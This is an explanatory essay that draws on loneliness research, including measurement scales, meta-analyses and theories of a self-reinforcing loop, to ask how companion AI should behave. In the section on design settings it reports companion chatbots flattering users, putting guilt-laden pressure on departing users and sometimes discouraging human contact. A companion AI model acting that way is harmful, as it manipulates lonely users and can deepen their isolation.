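# What research on reducing loneliness implies for how companion AI should behave

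## What loneliness is, how it is measured, and what companion AI does

Loneliness is the distressing feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, in number or in quality. Psychologists have measured it with questionnaires since at least the 1970s and have tested many ways of reducing it, including befriending calls, lunch clubs, conversation lessons and therapy. Millions of people now also talk to companion AI, meaning a chatbot or robot used for company or emotional support, whether or not the maker sells it for that purpose. The older research is relevant to companion AI because it compares company with other kinds of help. Reviews of it often conclude that changing how lonely people interpret social situations, and what they expect from them, reduces loneliness more than adding contact does. Companion AI mostly adds something like contact.

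### Loneliness and isolation

Social isolation means having few relationships or little contact, whether or not it hurts. A nurse who works on a crowded ward and lives with her husband and two children is not isolated, but she is lonely if she is waiting for a biopsy result and can think of nobody she would tell. A retired surveyor who lives alone outside a village, sees his sister on Sundays and likes it that way is isolated but not lonely. More visitors would not address the nurse's loneliness, and they might only annoy the surveyor. *Tackling social disconnection*, an umbrella review (a review of earlier reviews), therefore reports results for isolation and loneliness separately.

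The sociologist Robert Weiss divided loneliness further, as *Reducing loneliness and depressive symptoms in older adults during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains, into social loneliness, which comes from lacking a circle of friends to belong to, and emotional loneliness, which comes from lacking anyone truly close. The nurse has the emotional kind. A student who is new to a city and phones a devoted mother every night may have the social kind. The distinction will matter for chatbots because a program that listens well might stand in for a confidant, at least for an evening, but it has no circle of friends to bring anyone into.

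Loneliness is associated with earlier death, faster cognitive decline, and more depression and anxiety, but it is harder to say what causes what. *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Guided and Unguided Internet-Based Self-help Intervention* points out that most studies linking loneliness to mental illness took measurements at only one time. Still, there is evidence that loneliness and depression worsen each other, as do loneliness and social anxiety.

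### Measuring a feeling

The most widely used questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, first published in 1978. The full version has 20 items. Respondents rate how often they feel, for example, that they lack company, that nobody knows them well, or that there are people they could turn to. Answers run from 1 (never) to 4 (often), and totals from 20 to 80. Researchers reverse the scoring of positive items, such as having people to turn to, so that a higher total always means more loneliness. The current wording avoids the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Large surveys often use a three-item version.

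The scale predates chatbots, so someone who talks to a companion app every night might answer the item about company with the app in mind. Their loneliness score would then fall even though their relationships with other people had not changed. The debate over companion AI is partly about whether to count that as success.

A UCLA score is close to a trait measure because it reflects how a person generally feels and usually changes slowly. Many chatbot experiments instead ask participants to rate how lonely they feel right now, perhaps on a line from 0 to 100. A man might mark 70 before a conversation and 50 after it, yet have the same UCLA score at the end of the month as at the start. The drop in his rating is real momentary relief, but it is weak evidence of lasting change. De Freitas (2026) makes this distinction in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* when discussing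 his own earlier experiments, where the relief returned with each day's use over a week but did not build up.

People can find a remedy for loneliness helpful even if it isn't associated with being lonely less often. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Those who scrolled through short videos when lonely rated this about as helpful as others rated seeing a friend in person, but respondents with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often.

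### Comparing results across studies

Since studies use different scales, reviewers convert results to a common unit, the standardized mean difference (SMD). It is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

SMD = (mean of the program group − mean of the comparison group) / standard deviation

Suppose that after an eight-week course the participants average 42 on the UCLA scale, a comparison group averages 46, and the standard deviation is 10. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is (42 − 46) / 10 = −0.4. Negative values here mean less loneliness, though some reviews reverse the sign. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of −0.4 means the average participant scores lower than about 66% of the comparison group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the researchers recruit only very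 lonely people, the standard deviation is smaller because scores vary less, so the same four-point difference produces a larger SMD.

A pooled SMD comes with an interval that shows how precise it is. For example, *Tackling social disconnection* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of several studies) of social skills programs with an SMD of −0.38 and an interval from −0.62 to −0.15. The whole interval is below zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. But results varied considerably between the trials, so −0.38 is a poor prediction of how well any particular program will work.

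Studies of loneliness programs need a good comparison group because people tend to join when they feel worst, and many would have felt better in two months anyway. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to the program or a comparison group, so any differences between the groups at the start should be due to chance. As *Loneliness as Cause* explains, if the program group ends up less lonely than the comparison group, researchers can infer that the program made the difference.

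How well a trial can show why a program reduced loneliness depends on what the control group was doing. Often the control group is put on a waitlist and gets the program later. This controls for the passage of time, but not for the attention participants receive, their hope that the program will work, or the disappointment of those who have to wait. An active control gives the comparison group something too. *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness* describes a trial in which some homebound older adults received behavioral activation, a therapy in which people set goals for social connection and plan around obstacles, while others had a friendly video call every week. The therapy group ended up less lonely. If the comparison group had been on a waitlist, the same result might have meant only that regular contact cheers people up.

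Studies of AI must also choose what to compare it with, and they have more options. De Freitas describes experiments that compared a companion chatbot with watching YouTube, writing a journal, using a task-focused AI assistant, and talking with a human stranger. The chatbot did better than the first three and about as well as the stranger. Doing better than YouTube is weak evidence that the chatbot would help someone who would otherwise phone a friend. De Freitas also objects that two important studies of whether AI replaces human company, a four-week trial and a year-long panel, had no group that went without AI.

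### Four strategies

In 2011 Christopher Masi and colleagues published a meta-analysis that sorted programs for reducing loneliness into four groups, and later researchers have mostly kept this scheme. *A life less lonely*, a review of programs for people with mental health problems, describes the scheme.

The first strategy on the list is improving social skills. These programs usually meet in person, as a group, about once a week for six weeks to a year, and some serve young people with autism or social phobia. In a typical session, members might practice joining a conversation. The strategy assumes that the person wants company but lacks some of the skills for it.

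A social support intervention gives a person regular care or company. A standard example is a volunteer who telephones an elderly widower every Tuesday. The widower has to do little besides answer the phone.

A social network intervention gives people chances to meet, for example through a choir or a gardening club. Older reviews call this social access. Like the Tuesday call, it adds contact, but the organizer supplies only the room and the occasion and leaves making friends to the members.

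The remaining strategy is to change maladaptive social cognition, the habits of attention, expectation and interpretation that keep a person lonely, such as expecting rejection. The usual method is cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which people learn to treat distressing thoughts as hypotheses and test them by reasoning and action. For example, a woman whose colleague walked past without greeting her might think, "She can't stand me." The therapist has her write the thought down, look for other explanations, and recall occasions when the colleague was friendly. She might then ask the colleague to lunch and see what happens. *Contributions of loneliness to cognitive impairment and dementia in older adults* describes looking for evidence of connection as part of the training, to correct a lonely person's tendency to notice mainly social threat. Recent reviews often use a wider category,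 psychological interventions, which includes CBT, mindfulness and other work on thoughts, feelings or habits.

Masi and colleagues found the largest effect for programs that try to change social cognition. Reviewers can disagree about how to classify a program, since a CBT group works on social cognition but also brings people together every week.

### What companion AI is and who uses it

De Freitas defines AI companions as systems designed to respond with empathy and sustain a long-term bond, with no particular task to complete. He reports that XiaoIce has had over 660 million users, while Character.AI has 28 million active users, Chai 4 million and Replika 2.5 million. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report on a workshop that Stanford University organized with the AI developer Anthropic, describes companionship more broadly as "a mode of use, not only a product category". By this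 definition, someone who confides in ChatGPT is using a companion, even if the product isn't labeled as one.

The wider view fits the evidence better. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots about a year later, the number who described more than one kind of relationship with them rose from 153 to 180. Around four in ten described the chatbot as a tool or assistant, even though the platform is known for companionship. People also use general-purpose chatbots for social or emotional purposes. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) found that among Americans who use AI for these purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI.

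*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) also gives the most useful recent estimate of how many people use companion AI. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov screened a matched sample of 4,031 American adults who use the internet, and 27% qualified as companion users. The definition was broad, covering anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Entertainment was by far the most common, at 66% of companion users. Only 20% had turned to AI for companionship when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of internet-using adults. The estimate depends on how the question is worded, since 38% of companion users, or about 10% of internet-using adults, agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. Most companion users still prefer people, with 59% saying they would rather talk to friends and family, 11% choosing AI,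 and 27% valuing both about equally.

In Gallup's survey, 33% of young people used AI as a companion. They were lonelier than those who did not, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else had caused both the loneliness and the AI use.

General chatbot use has grown quickly, so more people might drift into this kind of use. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report a higher figure, 65% in the past week alone. Weekly use should be lower than overall use, so the two surveys probably reached rather different samples. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 69% expected AI to weaken human bonds. Yam (2026), in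 *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support.

### What a designer can set

"Companion AI" covers programs that behave very differently, and much of the difference comes from developers' choices. Developers can set at least six behaviors through training or the program's instructions.

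One setting is how readily the chatbot agrees with the user. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits, and 35% of the companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. Warmth is a separate setting, though the two often occur together. A chatbot can respond kindly to a user who has quarreled with a brother and still say that the brother probably meant no harm.

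Current chatbots can carry details from one conversation to the next, so a user who has mentioned a biopsy may not have to explain it again the following evening. Zhang and colleagues count this memory among the features that let an attachment develop over time. A developer can also decide whether the program waits for the user to open it or sends a message after a day's silence, which some users will find thoughtful and others will find nagging.

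De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all five put emotional pressure on departing users, including guilt appeals such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 27% of companion users said their chatbot at times seems to want to keep them talking.

Of the things companion AI does, what it says about other people relates most closely to the older research on loneliness. If a user writes that a friend has not answered a message for three days, the chatbot might reply that the user deserves better friends, offer sympathy and change the subject, ask what else could explain the silence, or help the user write a second message. Outright discouragement seems rare, as 6% of companion users report that their chatbot sometimes discourages them from talking with others. But that figure would not include cases where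 the chatbot offers sympathy without questioning the user's gloomy view of the friend.

### The question

One aim a developer can have in setting these behaviors is to satisfy users with conversations that they enjoy, rate highly and come back to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that most people want more social connection than they have and that chatbots could help. The other aim is steering toward people, meaning behavior that helps or encourages a user to form, repair or use human relationships. Linthicum reports broad support for this aim at the Stanford workshop, where a central theme was that companions should help people practice human connection, not replace it.

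The same reply will often serve both aims, but not always. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a trial with 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots for four weeks while the rest went about their normal days. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier than the control group, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would have considered the chatbots a success.

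Steering users toward other people is difficult when they have no one to turn to or don't want to be steered. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center wrote of living "a very isolated life" because of health conditions and relying on AI for social needs. The Stanford participants disagreed about when protecting adults becomes paternalism. It is therefore unclear whether a companion should give users the company they ask for or try to make them need it less.

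## Why loneliness can last: theories and the experiments behind them

Many psychologists think that lasting loneliness changes how people see others, and that these changes keep them lonely even when company is available. Others attribute lasting loneliness to the lack of a particular kind of relationship, or to circumstances such as bereavement and illness. A companion AI that is always kind and available looks more useful under some of these theories than under others.

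### The self-reinforcing loop

Cacioppo and Hawkley (2009), in *Perceived Social Isolation and Cognition*, compare loneliness to physical pain. Loneliness prompts people to repair their relationships, just as pain makes them pull a hand away from a stove. But people who feel cut off also feel unsafe, so they become alert to signs of rejection, often without noticing.

Suppose Martin moved to a new city last year. On Monday he texts an old friend, Ruth, to suggest a weekend visit, and by Thursday she hasn't answered. Because he already feels forgotten, he keeps checking his phone, and he notices that Ruth has posted a photograph since Monday. She could be busy or waiting to hear about her shifts, but he decides that she doesn't want to see him. He remembers the dinner she canceled in March more easily than the night she drove him to the hospital. On Saturday Ruth apologizes and asks which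 weekend he had in mind. Martin replies that it doesn't matter because he's busy anyway. Ruth concludes that he has lost interest and doesn't ask again, and Martin takes this as proof that she never wanted to see him.

He will be more watchful the next time he texts anyone, and the cycle starts again. He will probably also overlook his own part in what happened. Cacioppo and Hawkley write that lonely people may see themselves as "passive victims in their social world" even though their attempts to protect themselves drive others away.

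Most people who move to a new city don't stay lonely. *Loneliness and socioemotional memory* describes a model by Pamela Qualter and colleagues in which the same alertness can help people reconnect, for example by making them better at spotting a sad face, and does harm mainly when loneliness persists. *The oxytocin-attention loop of loneliness* (2025) proposes that attention turns toward signs of rejection only in people already vulnerable to loneliness.

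### Making people lonely in the laboratory

Researchers can't assign people to years of loneliness, so they make volunteers feel lonely for an hour and see what changes. In 2006 Cacioppo and colleagues used hypnosis to have some volunteers relive a time when they felt they did not belong, and others a time when they did. Cacioppo and Hawkley report that such experiments made people more anxious, more afraid of being judged and colder toward others. The experiments also made people angrier and more depressed, so it is hard to separate the effects of loneliness from those of a bad mood.

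Roy Baumeister and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a second kind of bad news. They gave students a personality test, then told some that the results pointed to a future alone and others that they faced general misfortune. Only the students who expected to be alone did worse on a test of mental ability. In related experiments, the same forecast made people more aggressive. Bad news about relationships therefore seems to have effects that other bad news lacks, although a forecast of loneliness is not the same as being lonely.

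In *Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents*, Towner, Thomas and colleagues (2024) had 40 people aged 16 to 19 each spend two sessions of up to four hours alone in a room. In one session they had no contact with anyone, and in the other they could message, call and use social media. After each session, they watched colored shapes on a screen, one of which sometimes came with a metallic screech, and rated how anxious each shape made them. The shape that came with the screech made them more anxious after both sessions than it had at a first visit without isolation.

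Online contact made the teenagers less lonely than total isolation did, but it made no significant difference to how they learned about the threat. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether contact through a screen calms the alertness that loneliness produces, but its evidence is only suggestive. The threat was a noise rather than a person, the visit without isolation always came first, and the researchers had excluded very lonely teenagers. They also found signs that loneliness strengthened the learning while boredom weakened it. Total isolation produced more of both, so the effects may have partly canceled out.

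### Attention, interpretation and memory

The evidence that lonely people notice rejection sooner is correlational and contradictory. *Loneliness and Hypervigilance to Social Cues in Females* cites an experiment in which people watched playground videos while a camera tracked their eyes. The lonelier they were, the more likely they were to look first at a sign of rejection. In another experiment, very lonely children had trouble looking away from such signs.

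Restrepo, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information*, found no evidence that words about rejection distract lonelier people more. They asked 414 people, in four samples, to name the color of a word's ink as fast as they could. A distracting word should slow people down, but lonelier participants were no slower to name the color of words about rejection. The task seems to have worked, since in the three samples that included a standard version, people were about a tenth of a second slower when the word named a different color from its ink. Restrepo and colleagues suggest that loneliness might affect other parts of attention, and they cite an experiment with spoken words in which a negative tone of voice did distract lonely people.

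The bias may come later, when people interpret what they have seen, a possibility that *Loneliness and Hypervigilance to Social Cues in Females* also raises. If so, Martin notices the same things anyone would but draws a gloomier conclusion from them.

Research on interpretation supports the loop better. *Revisiting the cognitive and behavioral aspects of loneliness* summarizes a review by Annette Spithoven and colleagues, who found that lonely people tend to read social information negatively, expect rejection and think poorly of themselves and others. Floyd, Ray and Boumis (2025), in *Cognitive Distortions Associated with Loneliness*, asked the loneliest 237 of 1,000 American adults about their habits of thought. One common habit was mindreading, or assuming you know what others think, as Martin does with Ruth. Less lonely people did not answer these questions, so the survey can't show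 that mindreading is more common among the lonely.

It is also unclear whether the bias is specifically about other people. Grocott et al. (2024) found only one earlier study that had checked. In that study, participants read short social and non-social scenarios and rated how likely a bad outcome was. Lonelier people rated bad outcomes as more likely in both kinds, which might reflect general anxiety or low mood.

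Some evidence suggests that how people interpret social situations affects how lonely they feel, as well as the reverse. According to *Developing loneliness interventions for people with personality disorders*, a single session of training in how to interpret such situations reduced hostile interpretations, perceived threat and loneliness. If Martin learned to see Ruth's silence as probably innocent, he might feel less lonely even before she answered.

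Some evidence on memory also fits the loop. In two experiments, *The impact of loneliness on the self-reference effect* found that lonelier people recognized negative words better than positive ones, while less lonely people recognized both about equally well. But recognizing words on a list is very different from remembering what a friend did, and the experiments can't show whether Martin dwells on the canceled dinner or forgets the drive to the hospital. If he forgets the drive, a friend might help him more by reminding him of it than by arguing with him about the dinner.

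### Guarded behavior and cold replies

Diary studies are closer to ordinary life than experiments with word lists. In one that Cacioppo and Hawkley describe, a beeper went off at random nine times a day for a week, and participants recorded what they were doing and how they felt. Lonely people had more negative and less satisfying interactions, which led to worse moods and worse interactions later. Negative interactions also affected mood for longer than positive ones.

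For *Does Loneliness Modulate Social Threat Detection in Daily Life?* (2025), Shao, Beck and colleagues asked 123 adults aged 46 to 74 to report five times a day for 20 days. When people felt lonelier than usual, they also saw more social threat and told others less about themselves. Because people reported loneliness and threat at the same moment, the study can't show which came first. The link between loneliness and threat was also no stronger in people who were lonely in general, although the loop is supposed to explain lasting loneliness.

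Experiments give better evidence that feeling shut out makes people guarded. *From social exclusion to interpersonal alienation among Chinese college students* cites a series of experiments in which excluded people disclosed less about themselves than others did. Disclosing less matters because people usually become close by telling each other about themselves.

A person can be guarded without thinking badly of others. Bellucci, Imada and colleagues (2025), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of maladaptive behaviors in loneliness*, discuss a game in which one player decides how much money to send to another. The experimenter triples the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. In simplified form, the model that best explained lonely players' choices is:

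value of sending = τ × expected return − (1 − τ) × amount sent

Here τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how willing the player is to rely on an expectation. Suppose a player could send 4 coins, which become 12, and expects to get half, or 6, back. With a τ of 0.5, sending is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the player sends the coins. With a τ of 0.3, sending is worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1, so the player keeps them, despite having the same opinion of the other person.

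Lonelier players had a lower τ, which explained their distrust better than a model of biased learning about their partners. Bellucci and colleagues also cite experiments in which lonelier people gave extra weight to a partner's dishonesty, so lonely people may have both problems. If τ is the problem, Martin may think Ruth would probably say yes and still not ask. Talking him out of his gloomy view of her would not be enough. He would also need to take the risk and find out that he can bear it.

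The last link, in which other people respond coldly, has the least direct evidence. Cacioppo and Hawkley rely partly on the Framingham Heart Study, which recorded who knew whom in an American town over many years. Lonely people tended to lose ties and move toward the edge of their social networks, and their friends tended to become lonelier too. But the data don't show how this happened. Friends may have cooled toward someone who seemed uninterested, or a shared event such as a factory closure may have made the whole group lonelier.

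Company may also be less rewarding for lonely people. Cacioppo and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people as they looked at pleasant pictures. In lonely participants, a region involved in reward responded less to pictures of people than to pictures of objects, while in the other participants it responded more to pictures of people. This would help explain why extra contact sometimes disappoints, but the evidence is weak because the sample was so small.

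No study described here follows the same people through the whole loop. The experiments suggest that a short spell of loneliness makes people more wary, and the diaries show that loneliness, perceived threat and reticence rise together. It is plausible to infer from these findings that the loop keeps people lonely for years.

### Missing relationships and real losses

Weiss, who distinguished emotional from social loneliness, thought that a close attachment and a group of friends each provide something the other can't. A widow will not get over the loss of her spouse by joining a choir, even if she enjoys the singing. A newcomer with a loving husband may still need a group of friends. For Weiss, the important question is which relationship is missing, and a person can be lonely without having a distorted view of others.

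The usual definition of loneliness comes from the psychologists Letitia Anne Peplau and Daniel Perlman, who in the early 1980s described it as a gap between the relationships people want and the ones they believe they have. A woman who wants three close friends and believes she has one can narrow the gap by making more, deciding that one is enough, or realizing that a neighbor she considered an acquaintance is a friend. Changes in relationships, wants, or beliefs can also widen the gap. For example, a student who was content with two friends may become lonely after moving into a dormitory where everyone else seems to have ten.

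Some lonely people see their situation accurately. A man of 88 may have outlived his friends, a woman with a chronic illness may be unable to leave her flat, and a parent with two jobs may have neither the time nor the money to see anyone. Others are lonely because people do reject them. *Low Self-Control* (Stavrova, Ren and Pronk, 2021) found across four studies that people who fail to control themselves in ways that affect others are more likely to be ostracised, which then predicts greater loneliness. If someone's friends have stopped inviting him because he keeps losing his temper, he needs to work on his temper more than on his suspicion that they are avoiding him.

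Bellucci and colleagues object that most research treats loneliness as an individual's problem when part of the problem lies in how societies are organized. They favor giving people a community to belong to, partly because they expect a safe group to prevent the biases from forming. Their proposal is compatible with the loop, and the two accounts can describe the same person at different times. For example, Martin is wrong about Ruth on Thursday, but by the following month she really has stopped writing.

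### What the theories predict for a companion

If the loop is what keeps Martin lonely, a kind chatbot might not change it. The chatbot answers within seconds at any hour, so he learns to expect replies from it but learns nothing about Ruth. He would feel better while talking to it but be just as wary the next time he texted a friend.

The trust model leads to the same prediction. A chatbot can't snub him or repeat his secrets to their friends, so he has little to lose by confiding in it. If the potential loss in the formula is zero, confiding is worthwhile for anyone who expects a kind reply, even with a very low τ. Lonely people might therefore open up to chatbots easily without becoming any more willing to take a risk with a person. (The company that stores his conversations could still leak them, but that is probably not the risk on his mind.)

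A companion could also make the bias worse. If Martin writes that Ruth obviously doesn't care about him and the chatbot agrees, he may become surer of his mistake. Even without agreeing, the chatbot might do harm if he spends his evenings talking to it instead of seeing people who could prove him wrong. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* suggests that very lonely people may turn to virtual companionship to avoid the pressure of meeting others face to face.

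More hopefully, safe practice might soften the bias. Martin could rehearse asking Ruth for another date, or the chatbot could ask what else her silence might mean. If he recalls bad episodes more easily than good ones, a program that stores past conversations could remind him of the drive to the hospital. This can reduce his loneliness through the loop only if he carries it over to people. Researchers should therefore measure whether he answers Ruth differently, since his rating of the chatbot is a poor guide to that.

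If Weiss is right, an AI companion should help the widow, who lacks a confidant, more than the newcomer, who lacks a circle of friends. In Peplau and Perlman's account, the result depends on what users count as a relationship. Cacioppo and Hawkley note that loneliness makes people more inclined to see human qualities in pets and gadgets, so many users may count a chatbot. But a companion that is never tired or busy could raise what users expect of their friends. That would widen the gap between the relationships they want and the ones they have, even if their friends had not changed.

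For the woman who can't leave her flat, an AI companion may fill a real gap. She has no mistaken belief for it to confirm, and if nobody was going to visit that evening, she loses nothing by spending an hour with a chatbot. Telling her to reach out to friends could be useless or insulting. But temporary relief doesn't necessarily mean the gap has closed. *Helping the heart grow fonder during absence* found that people whom researchers had made slightly lonely felt connected again after just daydreaming about someone they loved.

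## What meta-analyses say about which interventions work

If gloomy expectations keep people lonely, programs that address those expectations should reduce loneliness more than programs that provide company. *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested this prediction, and the randomized trials supported it. Two of its four authors, John Cacioppo and Louise Hawkley, had themselves described how loneliness and these expectations reinforce each other. Later meta-analyses, which draw on many more trials, mostly still find psychological interventions most effective, but by a smaller margin, and it is now unclear whether therapy reduces loneliness more than singing in a choir does.

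### Twenty randomized trials

Masi and colleagues searched for studies, published between 1970 and September 2009, of programs meant to reduce loneliness. Fifty studies reported enough data to analyze. Twelve measured a single group before and after a program, and their average SMD was −0.37. Another 18 compared non-randomized groups and averaged −0.46. The 20 randomized trials averaged only −0.20.

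The weaker designs probably overstate how well the programs work, because some participants would have recovered anyway and people who volunteer for a program may be more outgoing than those in the comparison group. Small samples can also produce extreme results. One before-and-after study of nine women distressed by how staff had treated them during childbirth reported an effect of −4.81. Masi and colleagues therefore based their main conclusions on the randomized trials.

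Within those 20 trials, the four that targeted social cognition averaged −0.598. Twelve social support programs averaged −0.162, two programs that created chances to meet people averaged −0.062, and two that taught social skills averaged 0.017, or no effect. The difference between the strategies was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and it was not significant in the before-and-after studies or the non-randomized comparisons. The finding that changing how people think works better than giving them company therefore depended heavily on four trials.

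### What the four cognitive trials did

The four trials are less alike than you would expect from their shared label. Chiang and colleagues (2009) studied 92 men in a nursing home in the Taipei area. Men in the program had eight weekly one-to-one sessions of reminiscence therapy, in which they shared memories, practiced expressing their feelings, and looked for good things in past relationships that they could bring to present ones. The effect was −0.97, the largest in any of the 20 trials.

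Conoley and Garber (1985) recruited 38 female students who were lonely and moderately depressed. A counselor saw each student in the program twice, for half an hour, and helped some of them reinterpret their loneliness. Compared with no counseling, the effect was −0.32, but the confidence interval ran from −0.96 to 0.32, so the sessions may have had no effect.

McWhirter and Horan (1996) put lonely university students into small groups that met for two hours a week for six weeks. The students learned to question their thoughts, acted out social situations and did homework between meetings. Students in the control group also met and shared their feelings, but their counselor suggested no ways of becoming less lonely. Of the four trials, this one comes closest to comparing cognitive work with sympathetic company. The effect was large, at −0.89, but only 22 people took part and the confidence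 interval ran from −1.77 to −0.01.

Williams and colleagues (2004) studied 200 navy recruits in basic training, chosen for depression or stress rather than loneliness. Groups of 10 to 15 met a psychologist for 45 minutes a week over nine weeks and worked on coping, distorted thinking, stress and a sense of belonging. Other recruits had weekly meetings about subjects such as swimming and personal hygiene. The effect was −0.36.

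Masi and colleagues acknowledge that the four programs differed from one another, but they argue that all of them included CBT or some other form of psychological reframing. That seems fair for the students and the recruits, although McWhirter and Horan also taught conversation and the navy groups may have helped recruits make friends. The description fits reminiscence therapy less well. A man who tells a kind listener about his life every week may come to expect more of other people, or he may just enjoy being listened to. If the second explanation is right, the most successful "cognitive" trial partly tested the effect of having good company.

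The average depends heavily on how one counts that trial. If each trial is weighted by its precision, the other three average about −0.40, compared with −0.598 for all four. An effect of −0.40 is still more than twice the average for social support, but the difference is much less striking.

Masi and colleagues write that effects in the randomized trials ranged from −0.79 to 0.40, but their table lists −0.97 for the nursing home trial and −0.89 for the university student trial. The table is probably right, since its figures reproduce the pooled effect of −0.598. The −0.79 in the text may be −0.97 with the digits swapped.

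### What counted as company

The randomized trials that offered more chances to meet people are just as mixed. There were only two, and both used computers. One gave chronically ill women in the rural western United States an online support group, and the other taught residents of retirement housing and nursing homes to use email and the internet. Neither involved regular meetings in person, such as a choir or lunch club, so their average of −0.062 provides a little evidence about the internet of the early 2000s and almost none about clubs.

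The two skills trials are no better as a test. In one, children with cystic fibrosis learned to explain their illness and handle teasing. In the other, older Dutch women took a friendship course that covered taking the initiative but also staying positive, so part of it could count as a cognitive intervention.

The 12 support trials range from telephone calls to pets. In one, friendly staff phoned older women on low incomes in Indiana, with an effect of −0.12. The largest, with 644 frail older people in Finland, combined stays at a rehabilitation center with group activities and had an effect of −0.17. In another, researchers put a caged budgerigar in patients' rooms for ten days. The patients with a bird ended up lonelier, though with 40 people this could easily be chance. Two more trials taught breast cancer patients in Japan and people with HIV ways of coping with distress. Another reviewer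 could reasonably have classed both as psychological, which would have narrowed the gap between the strategies because neither reduced loneliness.

Coding can also go wrong in the other direction. Among the non-randomized studies, Masi and colleagues classed a program for residents of assisted living facilities as social cognitive training. Residents learned about the brain and memory in small groups, with activities designed to help them get to know each other. That sounds more like a social club than therapy for a fear of rejection.

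### A much larger review

*Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (Lasgaard and colleagues, 2025) pooled 280 studies, with far more randomized trials than Masi and colleagues had. In the 122 randomized trials that measured loneliness within four weeks of the program's end, the average effect was −0.50, with an interval from −0.60 to −0.39. Psychological interventions again did best. But Lasgaard and colleagues rated the certainty of their estimates as low or very low, so the true effects could be quite different.

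The newsletter writer danvers, in *The Best Interventions for Reducing Loneliness*, lists the average result for each strategy: −0.59 for psychological interventions (interval −0.77 to −0.41), −0.46 for social network interventions (−0.72 to −0.20), −0.42 for training in social and emotional skills (−0.64 to −0.20), and −0.32 for social support interventions (−0.47 to −0.16).

All four intervals overlap, but two strategies can differ even if their intervals overlap, so it is better to look at the difference itself. Half the width of an interval, divided by 1.96, gives the standard error of the estimate. This is about 0.092 for psychological interventions and 0.133 for social network interventions. If the two sets of results are independent, then:

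standard error of the difference = √(0.092² + 0.133²) ≈ 0.16

The difference is −0.59 − (−0.46) = −0.13, and its interval is −0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.16, or roughly −0.45 to 0.19. Therapy could be clearly better than clubs and choirs, or somewhat worse. The same calculation comparing psychological with social support interventions gives a difference of −0.27 and an interval from about −0.51 to −0.03, so therapy's advantage over support is probably real. In a formal test that danvers cites, support also did significantly worse than the other strategies (p = 0.016).

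This changes the lesson of the 2011 result. In the newer data, creating chances to meet people works fairly well, and providing regular company, the strategy that most resembles a companion app, works least well.

### What the effects amount to

The effects are easier to judge as points on the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Masi and colleagues calculated a standard deviation of 8.05 from the control groups of six trials that used the full scale. Multiplying an SMD by 8.05 converts it to points, so −0.598 becomes a drop of about 4.8. Masi and colleagues chose not to convert −0.598 themselves because it came from only four trials. All the conversions below are rough.

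| Strategy | Masi and colleagues: SMD (trials) | Change in UCLA points | Lasgaard and colleagues: SMD (results pooled) | Change in UCLA points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | −0.598 (4) | −4.8 | −0.59 (48) | −4.7 |
| Social network | −0.062 (2) | −0.5 | −0.46 (22) | −3.7 |
| Skills training | 0.017 (2) | +0.1 | −0.42 (24) | −3.4 |
| Social support | −0.162 (12) | −1.3 | −0.32 (36) | −2.6 |

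The control groups in those six trials averaged about 41 points, while healthy older people living in the community averaged 31.5 in an earlier survey. A drop of 4.8 points would close half that gap, and a drop of 1.3 about an eighth. Someone whose score falls by five points might answer five of the 20 questions one step less lonely than before.

The smallest of these changes would be impossible to detect in a single person. Masi and colleagues calculated that the average effect in the randomized trials they reviewed, 1.6 points, is well within the questionnaire's margin of error. This is equivalent to an effect size of 0.198, which falls in the bottom 15% across 302 meta-analyses of social and behavioral programs, where the average was 0.50.

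The average effect of psychological interventions has hardly changed since 2011, while the other three have caught up. A shift toward therapy therefore can't be the main reason the overall average effect grew from −0.20 to −0.50. Clubs and befriending schemes may have improved, or the newer trials' results may be more inflated. The 2011 averages for social networks and skills training also weren't very informative, because each came from only two trials.

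### Groups and individuals

Whether a program is for groups or individuals seems to matter about as much as its content. According to Danvers, group programs averaged −0.59 in the newer meta-analysis and individual programs −0.31 (p = 0.004), a gap as wide as the one between psychological interventions and social support. An earlier version of the same review, which *Tackling social disconnection* summarizes, found a similar gap (−0.53 for groups and −0.31 for individuals). Masi and colleagues found no significant difference, and in their averages individual programs had the larger effect.

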